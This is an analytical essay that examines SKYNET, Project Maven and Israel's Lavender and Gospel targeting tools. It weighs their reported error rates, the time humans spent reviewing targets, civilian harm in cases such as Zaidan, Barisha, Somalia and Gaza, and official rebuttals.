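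A fairer defence of the NSA is that it didn't have to use a list of 4,400 phones, let alone 99,000. Those figures apply at a threshold low enough to catch half the couriers. When the analysts ran the model on the whole country, they looked at the 500 highest-ranked phones, 21 of which were already under surveillance. Random selection would have produced fewer than one, so the model had found a real pattern, and the analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

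It is less clear what the software had picked up. The phones already under surveillance did not all belong to couriers. The Intercept found that the visible part of the list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The NSA may also have begun watching some of these people because of how they travelled, in which case the software's results partly reflected the agency's earlier suspicions. The slides don't show how many of the other 479 users were couriers.

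### The reporter on the courier route

One slide names the user of the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden several times. The slide shows his photograph, lists his employer and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either. Hosni and Vulpiani write that SKYNET gave him the highest probability of anyone, but the slide compares him only with others who had travelled to those two cities.

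In a narrow sense the software had worked correctly. It was designed to find phones that moved like a courier's, and a reporter who covers al-Qaeda travels to the same cities and is in touch with some of the same people. Zaidan's work had brought him into contact with people who carried messages for al-Qaeda, including a man who handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice in 2002. More phone records of the same kind might not have distinguished a reporter from a courier, because the two differ in why they travel. Hosni and Vulpiani make a similar point about the word "linked". Zaidan was linked to al-Qaeda in that he interviewed its leader, but that is very different from working for its aims, and they doubt that any classifier could infer the difference.

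The slide named Zaidan's employer, however, so the NSA did not have to infer his job. The label "member of Al-Qa'ida" also seems to have come from a source other than SKYNET. Zaidan already had a number in a US government database of more than a million names with suspected links to terrorism, which suggests that officials had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. The slides contain no evidence for the label. People therefore seem to have judged him to be a member first, and his high score then appeared to confirm it. The analysts presented him as an example of what the programme could do.

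Zaidan's phone might still have been useful to the NSA as a lead. Bin Laden wrote in 2010 that someone might be monitoring journalists without their knowledge, and he named Zaidan. Zaidan objected that such surveillance stops reporters from speaking freely to their sources. Even someone who rejects that objection would need much stronger evidence to attack a person than to monitor his calls. A single score is not enough to tell whether the evidence justifies an attack or only monitoring.

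### A lead for analysts

In February 2016 Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might be behind the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. Its article opened with a 2014 remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA: "we kill people based on metadata." The remark shows that metadata contributed to strikes, but Hayden was not talking about SKYNET.

In a reply in The Guardian, Martin Robbins questioned whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* agrees with him on this point and argues that the output was probably one source among several. It adds that an informant on the ground can also be wrong, so the important question is how much weight officials gave each source. This is a reasonable reading of the slides, which assign a "human in the loop"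 to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. They also direct analysts to follow up a suspicious phone by looking for common meeting places, finding other phones that were there at the same time, checking for shared contacts and handsets, and comparing the results with known suspects.

These checks would have removed some mistakes, but most of the checks relied on the same phone records as the score. An analyst who looked up Zaidan's meetings and contacts would have found more apparent evidence against him. The instructions also told analysts to repeat the procedure with each new phone they found, so one wrong entry could bring other people under suspicion. Even a correct entry would not have settled whether anyone could lawfully attack the phone's user. Just Security notes that belonging to a suspect network is not enough to make someone a target under the law of war.

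No public evidence ties any particular strike to SKYNET's list. Zaidan and an American journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the US government because they believed it had put them on a kill list. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed Zaidan's claim. She accepted for the purposes of the ruling that he was on SKYNET's list, but found it speculative to infer from this that he was on a kill list. She noted that he had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had targeted.

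Kareem's claim, which rested on five near misses in Syria and not on SKYNET, lasted longer. The government then invoked state secrets, and the legal charity Reprieve complained that this let it withhold the allegations Kareem wanted to answer. An appeals court dismissed the case for lack of standing (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). The government never had to explain in that case why it had labelled Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda.

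## Project Maven: marking objects in drone video, 2017 to 2025

Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, started from pictures, unlike SKYNET, which scored people by their phone records. Maven's first software drew boxes around objects in drone video and labelled them so that analysts would know where to look. Over the next eight years, Maven grew into a system in which staff can pick a marked object, choose a weapon and order the strike from one screen.

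### A white dot on the screen

American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Analysts sometimes got through as little as 4% of the footage, Katrina Manson says in The Verge's interview *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). Manson is a Bloomberg reporter whose 2026 book is the source for much of the project's public history. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using computer vision, software that finds and names things in images, to review the footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. Al-Monitor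 (2026) describes its purpose as finding "objects of interest" that might be in view for only a moment.

The models learned from at least 4 million images that people had labelled, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. If the labels are "person", "vehicle" and "building", a model can assign only those three.

Work wanted the software in the field by the end of 2017. Maven reached a US special forces base in Somalia that December, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war. The operators found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes help them spot people and vehicles, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, Kraus writes.

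### Google's assurance

Google supplied some of the early algorithms. When its employees found out in 2018 and protested, a spokesperson said that the software flagged images for human review, was meant to save lives and was for non-offensive uses only. Manson told The Verge that her reporting does not support this. She said that many operators did hope to protect American troops and reduce civilian harm, but that the military intended the software for choosing targets. When she asked someone on the project about strikes, they answered "yeah, of course" and added that the goal of the intelligence was to "take out high-value targets".

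The first part of the assurance fairly described the model, which marked objects for people to review. But analysts nominate targets from the images they review, so flagging an image can be the first step of an attack. The use was non-offensive only in the flagging itself.

Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. Its withdrawal had little immediate effect on the war. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020.

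### What the operator sees

As well as boxes on a video feed, Cukor wanted a map of the battlefield covered in white dots, where clicking on a dot would show its coordinates, its elevation and whatever was known about the thing there. After Google left, he persuaded Palantir, a data-analysis company, to build what became the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "Maven" for the whole programme, including the models that detect objects, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform that displays their results along with other data. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

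Yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. A user can select a yellow box and see which aircraft or guns are within reach, compared by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm ranks the options. The user can then order the strike and watch the effect on the same screen. People are supposed to check the models' labels, a step CSIS describes as quick and straightforward.

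The coloured boxes convey more than the early ones did, because the label "potential target" goes beyond classifying a vehicle and suggests what to do with it. The blue boxes are a narrow safeguard because they mark only friendly forces and no-strike zones. A family car would not get one, so the absence of a blue box is no evidence that anyone may attack it. According to Defense One (2026), Maven generates targets not only from images but also by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones such as military intelligence databases. An old database entry can be wrong even when the camera is working perfectly.

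The system had its first big test in Ukraine in 2022, when officers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, working from Germany, used it to look for Russian tanks and positions. The models had been trained on desert images and could not recognise tanks in snow, so the team collected new satellite images and had the companies retrain the models within days or even overnight. The corps passed its finds to the Ukrainians, as many as 267 in a day, and called them "points of interest". Manson explains that the Americans regarded a "target" as something that had been through a formal process, and they stopped just short of that to avoid becoming a party to the war.

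Ukrainian forces therefore made the final decision, but sometimes within seconds of the Americans finding something, according to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The choice of words left the legal judgement to the Ukrainians but didn't give anyone more time to make it. One officer told Manson he approved the algorithm's conclusions "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'"

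The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has produced Maven's detection models since 2022. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then ran the agency, did not treat a detection as enough to decide who is hostile. To tell "enemy from non-enemy", he said in Defense One (2025), "you need to have layers", meaning further kinds of data and trained analysts.

### How often the labels are right

The published accuracy figures measure different things. Kraus reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong, which is a measure of precision. Manson also gives a figure for the first models in unfamiliar terrain. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, repeats it as "detection accuracy" below 30%, and at times below 10%. This could mean that the models missed most objects or that most of the boxes they drew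 were wrong.

In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and 30% in snow, according to the Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg. Read literally, this means that out of 100 tanks, soldiers would recognise 84 and the software about 60. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) adds that accuracy can also fall below 30% in desert where the weather changes the landscape abruptly.

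By those numbers, the software is less accurate than the analysts, but it can cover far more footage. Suppose 1,000 tanks appear at random across a month of video. Analysts who watch 4% of it and recognise 84% of the tanks they see will find about 34. Software that goes through all of it will find about 600, or about 300 in snow. This is the best argument for Maven, and it explains why officers kept using software that was wrong so often.

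The same figures do not include how many tractors and trucks the software would mislabel as tanks. If its precision were still below one half, as in 2018, the 600 correct boxes would come with more than 600 wrong ones, and someone would have to sort them. The comparison also covered only recognizing tanks, not determining whose they were.

Officials have since talked mostly about speed and volume. Whitworth said that latency, the delay before the models return their detections, had improved by 80% in a year, according to The Cipher Brief. In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*, he said that analysts had sorted through 40% more imagery. Either could happen without any change in accuracy. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven has helped with "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance in detecting,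 classifying and tracking objects. It gives no number, and it is unclear whether the models have reached that level or are only getting closer. MeriTalk (2025) reports that the agency has a scheme to accredit models for accuracy and reliability. Published results from that scheme would be more informative than these statements, particularly if they gave precision separately for snow, desert and towns.

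### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted claim about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET case study (Probasco, 2024). The study reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with about 20 people using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US history and which had used more than 2,000 people.

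The corps did this in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, in which units practise every step from finding a potential target to firing live rounds at a practice one. In the first round, in late 2020, units had to find an inflatable tank in the open at an army base in North Carolina, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Later rounds were harder, but in an exercise, unlike a war, the organisers know what is on the range, nobody lives there, and a wrong choice does no harm. Probasco did not set out to evaluate the software, and she does not report which measure of performance the two cells shared or how many mistakes either made.

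A second figure often appears with the first. Army leaders hoped the system would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco presents this as a goal, but by 2026 Airwars was citing Whitworth as saying that Maven could already do it. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Whether that is enough depends on what the other 1,980 people used to do. Cukor has said that before such systems, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If Maven mainly saves time on gathering data, a much smaller team could spend as long thinking about each target as before. CSIS takes this view and writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites no test of either.

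Manson's account of the same corps supports the opposite conclusion. The corps used to have people at six steps: assessing the approach, assessing the data, deciding to act, passing on the decision, firing, and reporting the result. With Maven, it kept people at only two, deciding to act and firing. She told The Verge that people could still supervise the rest, but that the assessments would rely on AI throughout. Passing on messages is clerical work that can be automated with little loss, but an analyst assessing the data might notice that a supposed tank is a tractor.

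In June 2025, Breaking Defense reported that the NGA was also circulating intelligence products that no person had worked on (Freedberg 2025). The agency puts a standard border around them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth said that commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know that a product "has not been touched by human hands".

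The border is a sensible precaution, since officers who validate a target have to judge how credible its sources are. But if an analyst copies the finding into a target folder without the border, a later reader may take it for a colleague's work. An officer who sees a yellow box on the map and then finds an intelligence report that agrees with it may also think that two sources support the target, when both come from the same detection.

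### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Barakat Ahmad Barakat was on his way home in a van with two friends. They had spent the day working at an olive press, he later told reporters, and the shortest road to his village ran through Barisha.

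Most American surveillance focused on the compound. Shabibi, relying on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Shabibi identifies this vehicle as Barakat's van. Helicopter fire killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

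General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed", according to NPR, the American public broadcaster. The rules of engagement base a judgement of hostile intent on conduct, and the only conduct McKenzie mentioned in public was the van's approach, which is also what a driver who lived further along that road would have done.

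The helicopter pilot also believed that explosions came from the van after the first hits, which could have meant that it carried weapons, and he fired a rocket at the men as they fled. The military could not confirm in its own report what had caused the explosions, according to an NPR broadcast carried by Finger Lakes Public Radio (2023). Larry Lewis, an expert on civilian casualties interviewed in the broadcast, called the strike a case of misidentification, in which forces believe that a civilian vehicle is a threat. NPR found no record that the Pentagon had contacted Barakat. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review it opened after NPR's investigation.

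As far as anyone outside the military can tell, the software correctly reported a vehicle at Barisha. The public accounts do not mention a label such as "hostile", so the commander and later the pilot seem to have made that judgement. Maven brought the van to their attention. If nobody had seen it, it might have driven past, or it might have come close enough for the soldiers on the ground to notice it themselves, with even less time to decide.

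Supporters of Maven can fairly reply that a van full of fighters would have looked the same, and that the detection would then have saved American lives. They also argue that better detection protects civilians. After a drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Software might well notice bystanders whom a tired crew overlooks. At Barisha, though, the crew saw the people in the van and took them for enemies, and a more accurate detector would have drawn the same box.

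### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One case cannot show whether Maven changed the number of civilians killed. Shabibi's investigation, published in November 2026, looked for a change by comparing Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia from the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures, and the deaths per strike in the last row are calculated from them.

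| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is correct. In the article, Shabibi concludes more cautiously that no evidence supports the claim that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi also concedes that other things changed at the same time, and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish what AI contributed.

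Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from more deaths per strike, but the evidence that strikes became more harmful is statistically weak. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with a little over 30 of the 153 later ones, and a gap of that size would occur roughly one time in four if the underlying rate had not changed.

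Looser rules for approving strikes are also a strong rival explanation for the increase. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that reported air strikes increased dramatically after the designation. Purkiss (2018), of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 strikes across Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the year before. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year.

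The dates make the comparison harder to interpret. The "before" period contains about 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones, while the whole "after" period falls under the loose ones, so part of any difference between the periods comes from the change in rules. The second period also starts in December 2017, but the operators in Somalia disconnected the software when it first arrived, so some of the strikes counted as "after Maven" probably did not involve it.

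The number of strikes is also uncertain. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars combines statements by US Africa Command with news reports, social media and documents that journalists have obtained. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) uses Airwars data on 329 likely US strikes, of which the command had claimed 245, about three-quarters. A UN analysis cited by Horn Diplomat found 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017 and classed 14 as US-supported. Airwars attributes 64 to the United States over a period only a few months longer. The two counts may define a US strike differently. Kenya was also bombing targets in Somalia at the time, which makes it hard to know whose aircraft hit a village.

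None of this rules out that Maven contributed to civilian deaths. It was meant to find more targets and shorten the time needed to strike them, so its designers would have expected strikes to rise if it worked. If the share of mistakes stays the same, more strikes kill more civilians. Colin Carroll, who was responsible for integrating the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which suggests that the team felt freer to experiment there. But the loosened rules should have raised the deaths per strike by themselves, and the figures would look the same if Maven had partly offset that increase. Palantir, asked about the findings, called its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali data neither support nor refute that claim.

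Airwars dates each incident, so a better, though partial, test would compare the nine months of loose rules before Maven with the months after it, when the rules were roughly the same. A fuller test would require knowing which strikes used Maven, and that information is classified.

The US military may not always know whether AI played a part in a strike. In February 2024 US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find them. One strike that night, on a parked car, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing nearby. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had been involved, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had,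 then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

Defenders of the Maven Smart System say that it makes targeting easier to audit because it stores data in one place and lets headquarters follow what units in the field are doing. That may be true of the data, but in al-Rawi's case the command either had no record linking the strike to the software or did not find one. Outsiders now have less information about strikes in Somalia than they had in 2017. The US command for Africa stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The Africa command had announced at least 104 strikes there between January and the start of December 2026.

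## Lavender and the Gospel: lists of people and buildings in Gaza

Outsiders studying Maven have had little evidence beyond strike records. In the case of Gaza, Israeli officers described to reporters two software tools they had used, and the Israeli military has publicly disputed their account. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other sites that an armed group may be using. Lavender, as the officers described it, scores people by how likely they are to belong to such a group. Both became known through the war that began on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, which governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240.

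The fullest account of Lavender is Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call based on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. Wood and colleagues note that public information about Lavender comes mainly from such interviews, so the many later papers that repeat the same figures do not confirm them. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), for instance, quotes a UN special rapporteur's 2025 report that Israel had developed systems to "generate lists of targets". This is evidence that the tools exist, which the military admits, but not of how often they were wrong.

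### A hundred buildings a day

Officers who served in the 2014 and 2021 wars in Gaza said the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value after ten days to three weeks of striking 100 to 200 targets a day. In 2019 the military set up a targeting directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to build a "bank" of targets before a war started. According to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, the directorate combines drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on how people move. The Gospel searches this material and proposes sites.

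Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the directorate's system produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas staff had at times produced 50 a year. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, quotes him and a member of the directorate who said staff worked from a checklist and felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A former officer said that a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

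+972 Magazine divides the sites Israel bombed into four kinds: ordinary military targets (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are high-rises and public buildings, which officers said the military attacked mainly to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. They made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war. The military said it was striking Hamas headquarters and other assets inside such buildings.

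One officer who had worked on power targets in earlier wars recalled looking for high-rises with "half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas". Another former official said every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it. If any such link makes a building a target, a search tool can find a reason to list almost any building, and nearly all its entries will count as correct. A looser definition of a target makes the software look more accurate, even as the list includes more buildings that the law of war forbids attacking.

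### How a score becomes a name

Engineers give Lavender data on people whom the military already believes to be militants, and the software looks for traits that these people share and that are rarer in the rest of the population. It then ranks everyone else by how closely they resemble this group. Human Rights Watch (2024) identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, based on a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The organisation believes that the lecture described either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

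"Unlabelled" means that nobody has established whether the remaining people are militants or civilians. The NSA's analysts had the same problem with SKYNET, but they had only seven courier phones to learn from, while Israel had files on many more militants. More examples help only if they are labelled correctly. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. Software trained on rescue workers' phone habits will give high scores to other people who communicate as they do.

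A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, gives examples of traits that could raise a person's score, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often. The book describes a "target machine" much like Lavender but doesn't mention Lavender by name, so Lavender may not have used these traits. If it did, the war would have made them far less useful. By late November 2023 the UN counted 1.7 million displaced people among Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, and an officer said that Palestinians were changing phones all the time.

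According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target. The Unit 8200 lecturer said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people made the final decisions.

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen each person.

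Officers then entered the names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", that alerted them when a marked man's phone appeared to reach his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military had a tool with this function, but not how it worked, and warned that phone location is too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular house. The officers said the military preferred to attack men at home because they were easier to find there.

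### Ten per cent of 37,000

Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. If the 10% error rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 were wrongly on the list. The 10% is a share of the people on the list, while SKYNET's 0.008% was a share of all ordinary phones. It was easier to produce a list that was 90% correct in Gaza than in Pakistan because the people sought were a much larger part of the population.

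Chance could have shifted the result somewhat. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 of the 37,000. A larger sample would narrow that range, but other weaknesses would remain.

The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, but Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer or civil servant could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. The military treats members of Hamas's armed wing as lawful targets, not everyone connected with the organisation. Abraham writes that the military knew 10% of those marked were not in the armed wing. If the staff accepted police officers as correct entries, the true share was higher.

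The threshold also changed. An officer called B. told Abraham that they attacked at a lower threshold "in a day without targets". The list had 37,000 names at its peak. Names added by lowering the threshold have lower scores and are presumably wrong more often. As an invented example, suppose staff took the sample when the list had 20,000 names, of which 2,000, or 10%, were wrong. If 30% of the next 17,000 were wrong, the longer list would have 7,100 wrong names, or about 19%.

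The size of the armed groups is another reason to doubt that the longest list was 90% correct. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, estimates in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that Hamas had 30,000 to 40,000 fighters and Islamic Jihad a few thousand more. If 90% of the 37,000 names were fighters, Lavender had found at least three-quarters of them and perhaps nearly all. Yet B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were. If Lavender had found half of the fighters, out of a total of 38,000 for example, only about 51% of the names would have been correct. The list's length is easier to explain if it included people who were not fighters, and B. said that when officers defined an operative more broadly, the software also selected police and civil defence staff.

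Some mistakes arose after a name was on the list. B. said the most common was that a marked man had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the military then bombed that person's home. Checking the name would not catch this mistake, because the name could be right even though someone else had the phone. If the name, the phone's user and his presence at home were each right nine times in ten, independently, about 73 of 100 strikes would hit the intended kind of person.

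Nobody outside the military knows how many strikes followed from the list. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and that the military stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said officers began tracking everyone marked by Lavender a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. The two accounts conflict on the timing. Because the number of strikes is unknown, multiplying the reported 37,000 people on the list by an error rate does not give the number of people killed by mistake.

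### Twenty seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the person was a man, often by listening to the voice on the phone. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake. The check would catch a phone passed to a wife but not one passed to a brother. B. said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from stamping approval.

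At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, which ten people could finish in three working days. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, or about 23 working days for 200 analysts. That would have been a large commitment in wartime, but not impossible for a military whose targeting directorate alone had hundreds of staff. Another officer defended the choice, saying that checking was worth an intelligence officer's time for a senior commander but not for a junior militant. He accepted that civilians would sometimes die as a result.

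Schmitt objects that critics take the 20 seconds out of context, because reviewing Lavender's output is only one of several steps. He is right that there was at least one other, since B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of likely civilian casualties. But that examination concerned harm to bystanders, so the additional steps would not have caught a man wrongly listed as a fighter unless someone also checked whether he was one.

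Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". B., however, described how long he chose to spend at one stage, in a system that did not require him to spend longer. His account could be right even if the whole process, from receiving a name to dropping a bomb, took hours or days.

B. also made the best case of any officer for the software. He trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in the room, including B., had lost someone on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Software may well apply a standard more steadily than a grieving soldier, but the people who set this standard were just as exposed to grief and anger. Several officers said that the attack had shaped the rules for bombing, and two described a mood of revenge.

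### The military's answer

The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) deny most of this. They told The Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the statement. A longer account by the IDF (2024) repeats this position and was still the official position when the military updated it in October 2026.

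| | Officers quoted by Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores almost everyone in Gaza | Organises existing intelligence on members of armed groups |
| What a person's inclusion means | After the sample check, close to an order to attack | Never enough on its own to identify a target |
| Who checks identity | One person, for about 20 seconds | An analyst, then an authorised intelligence officer |
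| How staff weigh bystanders | A fixed limit for all junior militants | A separate assessment for every strike |

The military describes a similar chain for the Gospel, in which the software suggests a site, an analyst examines the sources behind the suggestion, an intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. *JUSTICE* (2026), a legal journal, adds that advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets in a "Target Room", and that the software is used only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase.

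Such a process could have found many of the mistakes that the officers described. But the military's account describes its rules, and the officers were talking about what happened in practice during a few weeks in 2023. Officers under pressure can skip an independent examination even when the rules require it. The military could answer the charge more fully by publishing how long analysts spent on each person in October and November 2023 and how many names they rejected.

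In its April statement, the military denied using any AI that picks out terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This denial is harder to reconcile with the public evidence, because the Unit 8200 lecturer had described a tool, first used in 2021, for "finding new terrorists" by their likeness to known ones. The denial could still be true of Lavender if the lecture was about another tool, or if the military had since stopped using that tool. Schmitt says that Lavender has no predictive function, but he means that it does not forecast who will join an armed group. The lecturer described a different task, estimating whether someone already belongs to one.

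Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses either tool, and he defends what they could do if used carefully. He argues that an analyst who can see every relevant report at once is less likely to miss the one showing that a suspect is a civilian. He thinks that in some circumstances failing to use such tools might even breach the duty to take precautions. His argument works for a database that an analyst consults about someone already under suspicion, but it is much weaker when the suspicion comes from a ranking, since the analyst may then have little evidence besides the score.

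The military also said, in a statement to The Washington Post carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. It published no comparison to support this. In December 2024, The Jerusalem Post reported that senior officers in the military disagreed about whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny and whether the focus on AI had weakened Israeli intelligence.

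### The rules around the software

Several accounts place more of the responsibility on commanders than on the software. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, an April 2024 article that the campaign group JFJFP republished, makes this point in its title. In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) argues that a military's operating procedures ultimately determine the effect of such software.

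The officers said that in earlier wars the Israeli military marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, after officers had built a case against each one. After 7 October it extended this to every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever his rank, and the list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands. Two officers said the military allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. An American general who had helped run the campaign against Islamic State told a magazine that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

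A simple calculation shows how much these rules mattered. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the military strikes 100 such houses and ten of the marked men are not fighters. The strikes kill 90 fighters and 1,010 civilians. With a perfect list, the military would spare those ten households, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 900 civilians. A limit of five civilians would have ruled out all 100 strikes while the families were at home. B. said that when the limit briefly fell to five, attacking became "really difficult" for this reason.

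The software still mattered, because those rules would have killed far fewer people if the military had had only a few dozen names. By the 35th day the military said it had struck 15,000 targets, about 430 a day, compared with roughly 100 to 120 a day in the 2014 war. Sylvia takes the number of strikes as a sign that people were not meaningfully in control of every stage. A single Target Room working around the clock would have had less than three and a half minutes for each target. This supports Sylvia's view but doesn't prove it, because analysts may have examined many of the sites before the war, and several teams could have worked in parallel.

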